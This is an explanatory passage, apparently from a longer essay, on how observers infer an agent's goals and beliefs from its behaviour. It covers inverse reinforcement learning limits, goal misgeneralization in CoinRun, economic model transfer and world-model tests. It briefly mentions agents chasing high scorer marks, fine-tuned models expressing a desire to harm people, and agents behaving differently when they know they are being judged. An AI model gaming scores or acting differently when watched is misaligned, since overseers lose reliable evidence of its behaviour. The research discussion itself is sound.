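The observer also has to know what the change is. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the data. Data from several environments narrow the range of possible actions.

Similarly, an observer who knew that the Hugging Face agents wanted high scores, but not what they believed about the scorer, would have mispredicted them.

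Behaviour can also leave open what a system believes about the side effects of its choices. When the medical AI gives B instead of A, it might believe that this harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40 patients in 100 who would have recovered with A. It is even harder to tell whether the AI believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never rule out this belief.

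### When the objective is unknown

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. An economist does something similar when he infers w from the baker's price. The answer is rarely unique, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change an agent's behavior. For a less obvious case, suppose a delivery robot values a reward one step away at 90 percent of an immediate one. Its designer adds 900 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. When the robot is deciding whether to enter, the later loss counts as 900, so the two changes cancel. Its best route stays the same, and nobody could tell from that route whether the designer had made the changes.

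This ambiguity is harmless until something changes. If the robot becomes more patient and values the next step at 95 percent, the loss counts as 950, and a robot with the extra rewards has a reason to avoid the kitchen. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even if every assumption behind the inference is correct, none of the standard methods can guarantee a reward function that still recommends the right behaviour when the agent's patience or the results of its actions change. The methods can still guarantee this if only the agent's starting point changes.

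The observer must also assume something about how the agent turns its wishes into actions. For example, an economist who assumes the mistaken baker is rational will infer from her $5 price that she is kind, and will then predict too high a price when flour becomes more expensive.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which converts the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. For example, a baker who charges 6 dollars may want profit and be good at getting it, may want to lose money but be consistently wrong about how, or may want nothing and charge 6 dollars by reflex.

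Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the baker's behaviour isn't enough to identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as that the baker wants to do exactly what she does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A realistic account of her wishes and biases is probably more complicated than the empty ones. The argument is partly informal, since a program's length depends on the programming language. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being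 irrational.

This is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the baker, because an assistant that thought she wanted to lose money would do her a great deal of harm. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict her. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so all the explanations make the same correct predictions. In practice the observer has seen her in only some situations, and the explanations can predict different things in the rest.

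### How much do small mistakes matter?

Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct assumption about the agent leads to a nearly correct objective only for some kinds of assumption. If the observer assumes that the agent always takes the best action, any departure from that can spoil the inference. It is safer to assume that the agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities that follow the exponential formula in the measure of goal-directedness. The inferred reward will then recommend the right actions, even if the observer misjudges how careless the agent is, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and the best one most often.

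Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that any mistake about the agent's patience, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of mistakes about what the agent's actions lead to. In 2022 they had supposed that a slight mistake about patience would lead to a similar reward function, but left the question for later work.

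In the kitchen example, an observer who thinks the robot values the next step at 90 percent of the current one will treat the reward functions with and without the kitchen points as equivalent, and may infer either. If the true figure is 91 percent, they are not equivalent, because with the kitchen points, entering loses the robot 10 points overall. If the robot gained 900,000 points on entering and lost a million on leaving, the overall loss would be 10,000. A smaller mistake by the observer requires larger kitchen points to produce the same loss, but nothing in the robot's behaviour limits their size.

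Small errors in the record of behaviour can be as harmful. Suppose one agent slightly prefers A to B and chooses A 50.1 percent of the time, while another slightly prefers B and chooses A 49.9 percent of the time. An observer would need about a million choices to tell these opposite preferences apart with any confidence.

These worst-case results prove that an inference can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often it does. Skalse and Abate point out that an observer who could rule out odd reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problem, but only if the true reward function was not among those ruled out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the results about patience and the effects of actions should apply to most models of how agents choose.

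### The same skill with another goal

An early experiment showed this ambiguity in trained AI systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had required the same moves throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

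They call this *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task, since the failure might otherwise come from a lack of skill.

In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. In a maze, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

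Even within one agent, different parts may learn to pursue different things. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and the researchers found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

These were small networks that played simple games, but language models can also generalize from the same training in different ways. In the insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, whether a model began to express a desire to harm people depended on whether the requests had asked for insecure code, so an observer who had seen only the code could not have predicted which models would do so.

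### Economic models in new domains

Inferring an objective is so uncertain that an observer might prefer to extrapolate from past behaviour without assuming one. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. It used data from 44 groups of people who reported how much money they considered as good as various gambles. The economic models were expected utility, with one adjustable number for attitude to risk, and prospect theory, with four. The alternatives were two flexible statistical methods that assume nothing about what people want, one of which was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

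When the researchers fitted and tested each method on the same group, the flexible methods did better in 38 of the 44 groups, but only slightly. Prospect theory's error was on average 6 percent larger than the random forest's. The researchers then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another, and divided the resulting error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself. With the best and worst 5 percent of cases left out, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods' similar performance within a group therefore did not show how much worse the random forest could do in a new one.

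The flexible methods had trouble mainly with new gambles rather than new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at 30 groups that had evaluated nearly the same set of gambles, both kinds of method transferred about equally well.

Suppose someone values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit this answer perfectly. The same person then values a gamble that pays 20 dollars with a probability of 10 percent, and 10 dollars otherwise, at 11 dollars. Expected utility predicts just under 11, using the attitude to risk estimated from the first gamble. The tree was fitted only to the answer of 3, so it predicts 3 again.

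A model of the baker has the same advantage over a list of her prices. If she has always charged 5 dollars when a loaf cost 2, the list gives no reason to expect a different price when the cost doubles, while the model with a w of 0.4 predicts 6.25 dollars. But the model has to include the objectives that matter in the new situation, and neither the model nor the list would have predicted her village price from what she did at the kiosk.

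The economic models' advantage shrank when the researchers fitted every method to three groups instead of one. The basic version of the researchers' forecasts of future errors assumes that the new group is drawn at random from the same population of groups as the old ones. A group under a policy that nobody has tried may not meet this assumption. For such cases, Andrews and colleagues suggest checking how well predictions carried over from before to after comparable changes in the past.

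### Choosing cases where the candidates disagree

A few well-chosen cases can be more useful than a long record. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels. In those levels, an agent that only went right would usually miss the coin.

An observer can use the same idea to test an agent. Suppose the economist sees a baker charge 5 dollars and has three explanations. She may be kind, with a w of 0.4. She may be mistaken about demand. Or she may care only about profit and earn 2 dollars on cakes for every loaf she sells. Before running any test, he can work out what each baker would charge:

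| | Ordinary day | A loaf costs 4 dollars | She sees reliable sales records | She has no cakes to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind baker | 5.00 | 6.25 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistaken baker | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Baker with cakes | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

A thousand ordinary days would not help him choose. The rise in cost would distinguish only the kind baker from the other two, and only by 25 cents. Showing her the records and also watching her on a day without cakes would let him choose.

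Well-chosen tests can also reveal what an agent believes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give an agent a series of either-or goals and observe which option it attempts each time. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option it considers more likely to succeed. From enough such choices, an observer can estimate the probabilities in the agent's world model. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer tasks. If an event has a probability of one half and the agent does as well as possible, the error is at most 10 percentage points when the agent can handle goals with 51 successive steps, and at most 5 points when it can handle 201.

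This is a much better position than that of the medical AI's observer, who sees the system pursue only one goal. But Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment, whereas the medical example depends on hidden differences between patients. They also prove that the method reveals nothing about an agent that pursues only immediate results.

Any such test can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level instead of going right, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out. The test is also reliable only if the agent treats it like any other case. If the baker learns that the economist is judging her kindness, a low price that day is weak evidence of what she will charge the next week.
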